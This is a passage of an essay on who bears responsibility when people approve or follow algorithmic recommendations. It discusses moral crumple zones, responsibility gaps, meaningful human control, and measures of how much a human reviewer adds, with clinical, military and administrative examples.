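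One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Amid confusing alarms, one of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

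She found a similar pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own braking system was switched off while Uber's software was driving.

Elish doesn't think that the human operator always gets the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its software and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and the facts came out slowly enough for investigators to find the fault before the newspapers blamed anyone. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside.

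Her main cases involve machines that were already acting when a person had to step in, so they resemble Northside more than Southside. The same is true of the F-18. An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought undeserved because the crews had followed their training. Blame can evidently fall on whoever is closest to a machine, whether or not the machine needed their approval. An approval step adds a signature, so each of Southside's 20 wrong prescriptions has a doctor's name on it. If a third hospital involved no doctors, the only people to name would be its managers and the company that sold the model, and they are the ones who could fix it.

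The most detailed criticism of approval steps is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and because the policies assume they can, governments find it easier to justify faulty or controversial algorithms. Where a rule restricts only fully automated decisions, an agency can avoid it by having an employee rubber-stamp the output. If something then goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, officials blamed poor detective work.

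Green would require agencies to show beforehand that an algorithm suits the job and that evidence supports any human oversight they propose, and then to seek public approval. This is a good argument against treating a reviewer's approval as a safeguard until someone has tested it, but a weaker argument that recommending is worse than acting. An agency that dismissed its reviewers and kept a bad algorithm would help nobody. The approval step does harm when it persuades people to adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected, so the right comparison is often with having no system at all.

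### Agreement and trusted advisers

The counterfactual argument has trouble with cases in which people agree. Suppose three judges hear an appeal and all vote to allow it. If any one of them had been absent, the appeal would still have succeeded by two votes to none, so the first premise implies that none of the three decided it.

The same test also applies to the machine. In *State v. Loomis*, a case that Green discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a judge's use of a COMPAS risk score partly because the judge said that the sentence would have been the same without it. If a program had also recommended exactly that sentence, removing either the judge or the program would have changed nothing, so by that test neither would have decided the sentence.

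Critics can repair the premise by saying that a person decides only if their answer depends on their own judgement, so that they would have answered differently if the case had struck them differently. The three judges meet this condition. So does a doctor who reads every file and happens to agree with the software each time, but a doctor who clicks without reading does not. The repair is worth making, but it means that a perfect acceptance rate, the critics' simplest piece of evidence, no longer shows that the person was superfluous, since both doctors accept every recommendation.

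Trusted advisers are a harder problem. A patient who always does what her surgeon recommends and a small business owner who signs whatever the accountant prepares both seem to fail even the repaired test, yet it sounds odd to say that neither has decided anything. They may also be right to defer. Raz held that an authority is normally justified if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by judging for themselves. If a doctor working alone makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the software makes 20, a doctor who insists on deciding harms 40 more patients.

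The most direct reply is to accept that the surgeon decides. People readily say that a minister runs the country when a weak king signs everything, and they may add that the country is better for it. Whether somebody decided is a separate question from whether they should have. A doctor can be right to defer to the software and, for the same reason, not be the one who chose the drug.

Another reply is that trust in a human adviser usually has limits. The patient would object if the surgeon proposed to remove a healthy leg, and she can ask for reasons or go elsewhere. Raz also required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains this as being able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy. A doctor who has read the trial of a tool can do this better than one who knows only that the hospital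 bought it. Himma rejects Raz's test altogether, arguing that being a better judge doesn't give anyone the right to tell others what to do. If he is right, good software may be worth following without having authority over the people who follow it.

The strongest reply, it seems to me, is that people who defer for good reasons have still decided whom to trust. The patient made that decision when she chose her surgeon, and she can reverse it. At Southside, a purchasing committee made that decision for all the doctors, so they chose neither the drug nor the adviser. A doctor who had tested the model and then chosen to rely on it would have a better claim that the prescriptions were their own, even if they clicked as quickly as everyone else.

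## The view that it depends on what the person can know and change

On the third view, people decide when they meet both the control condition and the epistemic condition, regardless of where the software stops. A doctor at Southside who had tested the model would know where it tends to go wrong, which matters for the epistemic condition. A doctor who must approve every order may still know too little about the model to meet that condition. At Northside, where orders go out unless somebody vetoes them, a medical director who understands the model and can switch it off may meet both conditions.

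Ignorance excuses only people who couldn't reasonably have known better. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, define the two conditions so that recklessness and negligence are no excuse. A doctor who has ten minutes for each file but opens none is therefore still responsible for the prescriptions, while one whose hospital allows only twenty seconds per file has a much better excuse. The conditional view distinguishes between these doctors, whereas the counterfactual argument implies that neither decided anything, since the patients would have got the same drugs without them.

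### Matthias's gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a long-standing and workable rule for who is responsible for what a machine does. The operator is responsible when the machine behaves as described in the manual, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule is fair because operators can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives them control over it.

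Matthias argued that the rule fails for machines that learn. He imagined a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose a route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars. Machines that learn by trial and error also must make some errors, so no programmer can promise to remove them all. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve the blame, and that society won't give these machines up.

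An approval step looks like an easy way to close this gap because it puts a person back in control. In an example from the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, a company buys recruitment software that a trusted organisation has certified as free of bias, but the software still discriminates against people with a rare combination of race and gender. The developers and the company are hard to blame, so the institute suggests that the software should only make recommendations and a human should decide.

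Matthias had considered this remedy in a footnote about software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. He called it "the trivial solution" and rejected it because the software was meant for places with no senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert to check it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. This objection is weaker now because hospitals use such software alongside doctors who are already there. He also wrote that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them to follow, which can be true even when an expert is present.

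Habli and colleagues examined one such case, the AI Clinician, an experimental system that uses 48 features of a sepsis patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour period. The doctor makes the final choice and, in their view, meets both conditions for it. But the doctor can't change how the system reaches its recommendation and often can't find out how it did. Doctors are accepting its advice blindly unless they work out the treatment for themselves, in which case they gain little from the system.

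This dilemma leaves out a third option. Habli and colleagues mention that some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the system could recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much. A doctor who knows about this weakness can check the recommendation by looking at the patient, without recalculating the dose. Knowing how a system tends to fail can be enough to catch some of its errors, though not those without visible signs.

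### Whose judgement the choice expresses

Even when everybody knows whom to blame for a decision, it may be unclear whose decision it was. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) distinguishes accountability (who deserves blame) from answerability (who can justify the decision) and attributability (whose values it expresses). The three can apply to different people, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision.

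Zeiser gives the example of Susan, a recruiter who wants a diverse workforce, likes signs of a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics. She has too many applications to read, so she uses software that ranks the candidates. She broadly understands the software but doesn't know exactly how it weighs experience against education, or what it does about diversity. If she follows the ranking, her choice partly reflects values she has never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. The gap exists even if the new employee is excellent, and even if the values built into the software happen to match Susan's, because she didn't know what the software's values were.

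The software's designers could close the gap by showing Susan the values so that she can endorse them, or by letting her change them. PETRUSHKA allows such changes only for side effects. They could also limit the software to facts. A program that reports only that a mole may be cancerous leaves the doctor to choose between removing it and watching it. But Zeiser points out that the program's designers had to choose what data to collect and how to classify it, and those choices reflect values too. Technical explanations don't always help. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model, but not whether that part was a good reason for its conclusion.

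People rely on other people's values all the time, as when a doctor trusts a clinical trial. Zeiser accepts this but thinks the value choices in machine learning are harder to inspect, because designers often make them by intuition. A more serious difficulty is that Susan's own values may not deserve much weight. She hires on behalf of a company, and an applicant might reasonably prefer a published standard to her feelings about workaholics. Zeiser leaves open which decisions should express an individual's values. The best candidates are probably decisions where someone is owed a personal judgement, as Susienka thinks a defendant is, or where the values are the patient's own.

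### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define meaningful human control in a way that doesn't require anybody to approve anything. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help a stranger fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply similar tests to people and machines working together:

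- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which they depend.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Correct results don't prove that a system meets the tracking condition. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To meet the condition, a system must also give the right answer when the circumstances change.

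A recommender can fail in the same way. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) describes a system designed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. From past records, the system learned to associate asthma with lower risk. Patients with asthma had survived more often, but only because doctors gave them intensive treatment. The researchers noticed this, and no hospital used the system. If one had, the system would have failed the tracking condition, because it would have recommended sending home some of the patients who most needed intensive care. It could also have failed the tracing condition, if the researchers had expected doctors to catch the problem while the doctors assumed there wasn't one. Both failures could have happened even if a doctor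 had approved every discharge.

If the researchers correct the error, and a senior doctor learns how the system behaves and accepts responsibility for its use, the system can meet both conditions without any change to the approval step.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an aircraft collision avoidance system that automatically steers two planes apart when they come dangerously close. Pilots can override it, but in a split-second emergency they normally defer to it. The system meets the tracking condition if it reliably responds to the danger the pilots want to avoid, but faulty position data could make it fail. It meets the tracing condition if, for example, the pilot understands the system, has checked it before the flight and knows they are responsible for relying on it. It would fail the tracing condition if its designers understood its limits but thought its use was the pilots'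 responsibility, while the pilots overestimated what it could do. Nobody would then both understand the system's limits and feel responsible for its use.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore deny that meaningful control of a weapon requires a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They think future autonomous weapons could be under meaningful control if people used them only for suitable operations, although they doubt that the weapons of 2018 could. Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system's use right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet them and is plainly guilty.

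The tracing condition is easy to meet in one respect, since it requires only one person, who may be far from the bedside. A hospital could meet it even if its doctors understood nothing about the system they use. The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons the system should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow them to be a lawmaker's or a designer's, which makes sense for a driverless car that has to obey traffic law whatever its owner wants. Susan's software could meet both conditions in this way and still leave her with Zeiser's gap.

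### What the person at the approval step needs

For the person who actually does the checking, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions. The person must have causal power, which means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it. They need self-control, so that they can choose an action and carry it out. And they must have fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk. On their account, someone who meets the first three is morally responsible, which gives a short formula:

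*effective oversight = moral responsibility + fitting intentions*

By this formula, a person can be fully responsible and still useless as a safeguard. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The racist has power, knowledge and self-control, and deserves the blame, but applicants would be safer if the racist could not override the system. Adding an approval step can therefore make someone responsible without making anyone safer.

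Sterz and colleagues also distinguish fake options from unattractive ones. A stop button that doesn't work is a fake option, and so is a veto that the organisation ignores by default. Halting a whole production line for no reason is possible but unattractive. The clerk who would be fired for departing from the list seems to have an unattractive option, so Shany and Shereshevsky would say the clerk has causal power. The threat affects the clerk's intentions instead. Sterz and colleagues give a milder example, in which people who must report each override may stop overriding when they can't easily explain why the system is wrong.

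A job can also make self-control impossible. If overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails, and calling this laziness would be unfair. Conflicting duties can cause trouble too. A human resources manager who has to invite the strongest applicants and also correct the software's unfairness may find that correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Sterz and colleagues also discuss showing people the software's output only after they have formed their own view.

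All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much is enough. A factory robot may need little more than a working stop button and someone watching, while a sepsis system needs much more. Leaving that open is sensible, but two people could accept all four conditions and still disagree about whether Southside's doctors meet them.

### Whether doctors alone should answer

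Companies that sell clinical software tend to say the doctor decides. IBM's Watson for Oncology gave doctors a ranked list of treatments, and Smith and colleagues quote an IBM consultant who said the system "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". If so, only the doctor is responsible for any harm.

There is a reasonable case for holding the doctor in charge responsible, since doctors already gather advice from colleagues and laboratories, and part of their job is to notice when it is bad. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, also leave clinical responsibility with the clinician, but they require that clinical judgement come first, that nobody force clinicians to automate, and that clinicians keep the authority to overrule the system. They also require that people be able to trace and explain the system's outputs, and that patients know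 about its use.

Smith and colleagues think that leaving doctors with all the responsibility is unjust. A doctor can ask a colleague to explain their reasoning but often can't ask the software, which the hospital bought because it finds things that doctors miss. The doctor is at fault for following a wrong recommendation, and also for rejecting a correct one if the patient suffers, but nothing on the screen shows whether a recommendation is correct. The company chooses to sell the software, and can foresee that the software will sometimes be wrong and that a busy doctor will sometimes accept the error. Smith and colleagues conclude that the company shares the responsibility, and that telling users to double-check doesn't remove its share. The doctor may even be less free than the company if a national body has endorsed the software, the hospital has paid for it and the patient wants it used.

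The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The requirements that Omeljančiuk and colleagues set are roughly the conditions under which a doctor could fairly be held responsible for the result. Where a hospital doesn't meet them, the argument for blaming the doctor alone is much weaker. How much blame a doctor deserves also depends on the case. A doctor who discharged a pneumonia patient with asthma on the software's advice would deserve some blame, because doctors should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But a doctor could hardly be expected to notice that a different set of weights would have put another antidepressant first. Sharing responsibility doesn't mean dividing a fixed amount of it, since a company's carelessness doesn't lessen a doctor's.

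Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, worry less that nobody will be responsible than that too many people could be. When several people could act, each may wait for somebody else, as bystanders do at an accident. They see a responsibility gap as a risk that arises when organisations handle this badly, not as an inevitable result of using AI. They describe a doctor who disagrees with software that scores cancer treatments but follows it because it has always been right before. The patient is harmed, and Bleher and Braun ask whether it is fair to hold only the doctor accountable. On the conditional view, the answer depends on how good the software's track record was. If it was long and covered similar patients, the doctor had a sound reason to defer and may have been responsible for the choice without deserving blame.

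### Whether a gap is always bad

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, argue that there is at least some reason to welcome a responsibility gap, which nearly everyone in this debate assumes should be closed. They imagine a government choosing between officials and an AI to decide who gets financial aid, where both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. Some applicants would wrongly lose the same amount of money either way. If officials decided, some of them would become responsible for wronging those applicants, whereas no official would have wronged anybody if the AI decided.

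This counts as an advantage only if being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. Punishment and guilt are part of the harm. To show that the harm goes beyond these, Munch and colleagues describe a parent who learns that their daughter and another woman have been in a fight, which one of them started and the other joined only in self-defence. The parent would hope that the daughter didn't start it, even if both women had died and nobody else would ever find out.

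One objection is that officials do something good when they decide correctly, and handing their decisions to an AI removes that good along with the wrongdoing. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more. Most people would rather judge two job applications fairly than judge three fairly and reject a fourth out of racial prejudice, even if each fair decision scored ten points and the unfair one minus ten, so that both options totaled 20. Another objection is that replacing doctors or officials for the good of their own consciences is paternalistic. Munch and colleagues answer that they have identified one reason among many, and they allow that other reasons may make it right to avoid gaps in most real cases.

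The argument is strongest where officials would be careless or prejudiced. An official who makes an honest mistake because of misleading information fails the epistemic condition, so there is less wrongdoing for the AI to prevent. Applicants also lose the ability to demand an explanation from the person who turned them down. Still, the argument does count against approval steps where reviewers have no real chance of catching errors, because adding those reviewers spares no applicant and makes them take part in the harm, or at least share the blame.

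### Where the three views part

The three views disagree first about whether a person's approval changes outcomes. Critics think it rarely does once people trust a system. Of the arguments for a difference in kind, only the one from safety depends on approval changing outcomes. On the conditional view, approval changes outcomes when the person has the knowledge, power and will to stop an error, and researchers can partly measure whether these conditions hold.

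The views also differ on whether the person who approves an option is responsible for it. On the first view they are, because accepting the option was their choice. Critics would hold whoever built or bought the ranking mostly responsible. On the conditional view, the doctor, the medical director, the company, several of them or nobody could be responsible. Experiments on whom people blame don't settle the question, since people may blame the wrong person.

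Finally, the views differ on whether a rule can rest on the distinction. The first view gives the simplest rule, because an inspector only has to check whether the software can act without a person. As Green noted, an organisation can get round such a rule by having someone approve the software's top-ranked option without reviewing it, so critics would regulate the ranking as if it were the decision. The conditional view fits the moral cases better than either but is hard to write into a rule, because an inspector can't easily establish what each doctor knew about each patient. Lawmakers would have to rely on things they can check, such as the time allowed for each case, training on the system's known errors, and protection for people who override it. These measures wouldn't ensure that doctors review the files.

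## Measuring how much the person adds to the decision

An inspector who can't establish what each doctor knew can at least count how often doctors accept the software's recommendations. The next three sections report these rates for clinicians, military personnel, and judges and officials. But an acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether anyone is exercising judgement, because a person who evaluates each recommendation can have the same rate as someone who accepts recommendations without evaluating them.

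### Two doctors with the same acceptance rate

Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. Dr Ahmed accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Dr Bell accepts 91.5% of each.

| | Dr Ahmed | Dr Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 90) | 85.5 | 82.35 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | 6 | 9.15 |
| Acceptance rate | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Right answers rejected | 4.5 | 7.65 |

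Both doctors accept 91.5% of the recommendations, but Dr Ahmed accepts 6 wrong ones and Dr Bell about 9. Dr Ahmed can partly tell good advice from bad, whereas Dr Bell rejects both at the same rate, as if choosing at random which recommendations to override.

Dr Ahmed's judgement may still not help the patients. Suppose a patient does badly exactly when the doctor accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Then 10.5 of Dr Ahmed's patients do badly, compared with 16.8 of Dr Bell's and 10 if the system acts alone. Dr Ahmed is taking part in the decisions, but the patients would be very slightly better off if the system acted alone.

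*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It counts relying too much or too little as one source of loss, and failing to tell good advice from bad as another. Dr Ahmed and Dr Bell follow the system's recommendations equally often, so the 6.3-patient gap between them comes entirely from the difference in how well they tell good advice from bad.

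### Agreement, switching and following wrong advice

A doctor who accepts a recommendation may already have planned to do the same thing. To find out whether advice changes people's decisions, researchers usually ask them for their own answer, show them the machine's answer, and then let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which used a procedure like this.

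Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no decisions this way. The doctor's first answer matches the machine's in 80 cases. In the other 20, the doctor switches to the machine's answer 10 times and keeps the original answer 10 times. The advice changed only 10 decisions, even though the final agreement rate of 90% looks like deference. The switch rate is 50%, because researchers count switches only among cases where the person and the machine first disagreed.

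Neither figure shows whether the doctor was right to switch. If the machine was right in eight of the ten switches, its advice corrected eight decisions and made two wrong. Those two are the clearest cases of following wrong advice, since the doctor had the right answer before switching.

Researchers measure over-reliance on wrong advice in different ways. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach that counts every wrong recommendation a person agrees with, even if the person had already made the same mistake. A newer approach counts only cases where the person began with the right answer. Under the older approach, a doctor who never looks at the advice can appear to over-rely on it by making the same mistakes as the machine.

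People also fail to take good advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI's help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. A second opinion that repeats a person's mistake can evidently make it harder to correct. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

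Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and the researchers simulated the AI in seven.

### Douer and Meyer's measure

The engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer have proposed a single number for how much a person contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from how well an observer could predict the final action from the machine's output alone. If the observer could always predict it, the person added nothing of their own. The formula is:

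*human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)*

Z is the action finally taken, and Y is everything the machine measured, inferred and recommended. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. The top of the fraction is how uncertain the action remains once Y is known, and the bottom is the total uncertainty about the action. The result lies between 0 and 1.

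Suppose a machine recommends "treat" and "wait" equally often, and a doctor follows each recommendation 95% of the time. The doctor then treats half the patients, so the total uncertainty is one bit. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the recommendation is:

*−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29*

The doctor's share is therefore about 0.29. It falls to about 0.08 if the doctor follows the machine 99% of the time, and to 0 if the doctor always follows it. This share differs from the proportion of decisions that the doctor changed, which was 5% in the first case.

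The formula's result does not depend on why a person departs from the machine's recommendation. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system contains no random noise, so they attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the person. A doctor who clicks the wrong button in 5% of cases gets 0.29, the same as one who overrides 5% of recommendations for good reasons. Dr Ahmed and Dr Bell would both get 0.42 if the system made its two recommendations equally often and each doctor overrode both at the same rate. A doctor who did the opposite of every recommendation would get 0, and so would one who read every file carefully and always happened to agree.

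These results are less odd if the number measures only causal influence, which is all Douer and Meyer claim it measures. It doesn't measure blame, and it can't show that someone is ready to refuse if they haven't yet had a reason to.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while an operator makes the final decision. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how well the weapon tells targets from other objects. When the weapon was more than twice as good at this as the operator, the operator's share fell below 20%, and when it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. The share was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only abort it, as long as there was no time pressure. By this measure, Northside's veto and Southside's approval step are equivalent.

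The operator's share was higher when the operator and the designers disagreed about how bad each kind of mistake was. In one comparison, where the machine was three times as good as the operator, the operator's share was below 10% when the operator and designers weighed mistakes similarly and 40% to 50% when they weighed them very differently. This fits Zeiser's example of Susan the recruiter. Someone who doesn't share the values built into a ranking has a good reason to depart from it, provided they know what those values are.

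A larger human share isn't always better. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played factory inspectors, accepting or rejecting items by judging the length of rectangles on a screen. An automated classifier also judged each item. Students who judged lengths poorly but had an accurate classifier should ideally have had a share of 12%. Their actual share was 46% because they overestimated their own ability. They would have been more accurate if they had always followed the classifier, so requiring a large human share would have made their inspections worse.

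For a single past decision, there is no pattern from which to calculate entropy. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore add a measure of how reasonable the person's choice was, given what they knew at the time:

*reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))*

U is the expected value of an option. Choosing the best option scores 1, choosing one worse by a tenth of a unit scores about 0.90, and choosing one worse by a whole unit scores about 0.37. The score can distinguish a slip from a sound override. But it changes with the units used to measure value, and somebody has to decide what each outcome is worth. The designers of the antidepressant tool faced the same problem when they set its weights.

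### One answer, a list or a restricted set

A list of options seems to leave a person more room for judgement than a single answer does. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Each physician chose treatments for up to six difficult sepsis cases, of a type on which the AI performed poorly. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

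| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | n/a |

The single recommendation did best, although only its lead over advice on which options to avoid was statistically significant. None of the three kinds of advice did significantly better than no advice.

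Physicians who saw one recommendation adopted it in 26.8% of decisions. Without advice, physicians chose the same treatment 8.0% of the time, so some of that agreement was chance. Many instead chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one on a grid of doses, and they tended to do this more when the recommendation was poor. In those cases, the neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this adapting the advice. An acceptance rate counts these choices as refusals, though the advice probably helped to shape them.

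A few physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Physicians who saw several options were more likely than unaided physicians to pick one of them, and this increase was about as large when the options were poor as when they were good. Some found conflicting suggestions frustrating. With hard cases and an unreliable system, a list gave physicians more options but did not make them better at rejecting bad ones.

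Lists may work better if they are longer when the model is less sure, as in a method called conformal prediction. Developers first run the model on examples with known answers and find a cut-off score that the right answer passes in, say, 95% of them. For a new case, the list includes every answer that passes the cut-off. The list contains the right answer about 95% of the time on average, though perhaps less often for difficult kinds of case.

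In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared these variable lists with lists that always had three answers. They recruited 450 people to identify objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or the types of thing that names referred to. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but people were more accurate with the variable lists in all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time with variable lists and 55.4% with fixed ones.

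People chose an answer from the list at nearly the same rate in both groups (92% with variable lists and 94% with fixed ones in the emotions task), so the improvement would not have shown up in acceptance rates. Accepting the model's top answer every time would have been more accurate still, at 67.2%. The model alone was also more accurate than the people it helped in the names task, but not in the photographs task.

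The advantage of variable-length lists may depend on the material. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) found that for easy images, variable-length lists were no better than a single answer or a fixed-length list, and sometimes worse. They helped somewhat with images unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the lists were short.

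Cresswell and colleagues did not tell people how the model ranked the answers on each list, so the order can't explain their result. In an ordinary ranked list, people may choose the top option because it is good or because it is at the top, and the positional bias on video platforms suggests that position matters. A hospital could separate these effects by finding cases where the top two drugs have almost the same score and randomly swapping them. If doctors kept choosing whichever came first, much of the acceptance rate would be due to the drugs' position on the screen.

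Some designers go further and forbid choices outside the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), 2,751 people labelled images. Some had to choose from the machine's set, while others could click "Other" and pick any label. Those who had to stay within the set performed better. But the restriction can also harm someone who would have been right alone, because the set may omit the right answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to limit how often this happens, with some loss of accuracy.

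The clearest case of people adding something to a machine that outperforms them comes from a game about fighting wildfires. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,600 people chose which burning square of a forest to put out next. An AI scored the burning squares, and the players it assisted could choose only squares that scored close enough to the best. With the best cutoff, these players did about 30% better than unaided players and about 2% better than the AI alone.

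These players had less power to refuse than a doctor whose approval is required, yet their choices improved the result. The restriction prevented bad mistakes and let them choose among squares that the AI rated nearly equal. On Shany and Shereshevsky's formal view, the players had lost some freedom, but a defender of the safety argument should be pleased. Hospitals and courts lack a game's agreed score, however, so people there may disagree about which options are nearly equal.

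### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known ways to prevent rubber-stamping, along with auditing a sample of agreements and requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If people have to give reasons only when they override the AI, agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing.

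Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" among the measures that improved reliance. These designs make people think about a case instead of simply taking the advice. Explaining the advice with examples or showing the AI's uncertainty did not improve reliance in the experiments they reviewed. Having people judge a case before seeing the advice also produces the record researchers need to count switches. But it takes longer, and a doctor with twenty seconds per file can't form much of a judgement.

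People who make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer may still revise it substantially towards that answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, participants moved on average about half the distance (0.51) from their own estimate to the AI's. They gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure.

Moving halfway isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, a pathologist estimates 30% and the AI estimates 50%. The average is exactly right. Averaging is sensible when two estimates are equally good and their errors are unrelated, but it does little good when both are too low for the same reason. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that the value of AI advice depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows. Relying more on the AI under time pressure can also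 be sensible, since hurried estimates are usually worse, but it means less of the answer comes from the person.

Designers can instead hide the advice when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Withholding doubtful predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

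### Whether people improve on the machine

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. A ranked recommendation already selects an action, even though a person still has to approve it. If the pattern holds for modern AI, much of the damage to people's judgement occurs when a machine starts to recommend, before it acts alone.

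In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether people working with AI do better than the better of the two alone. The analysis covered 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23). The losses came in decision-making tasks. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

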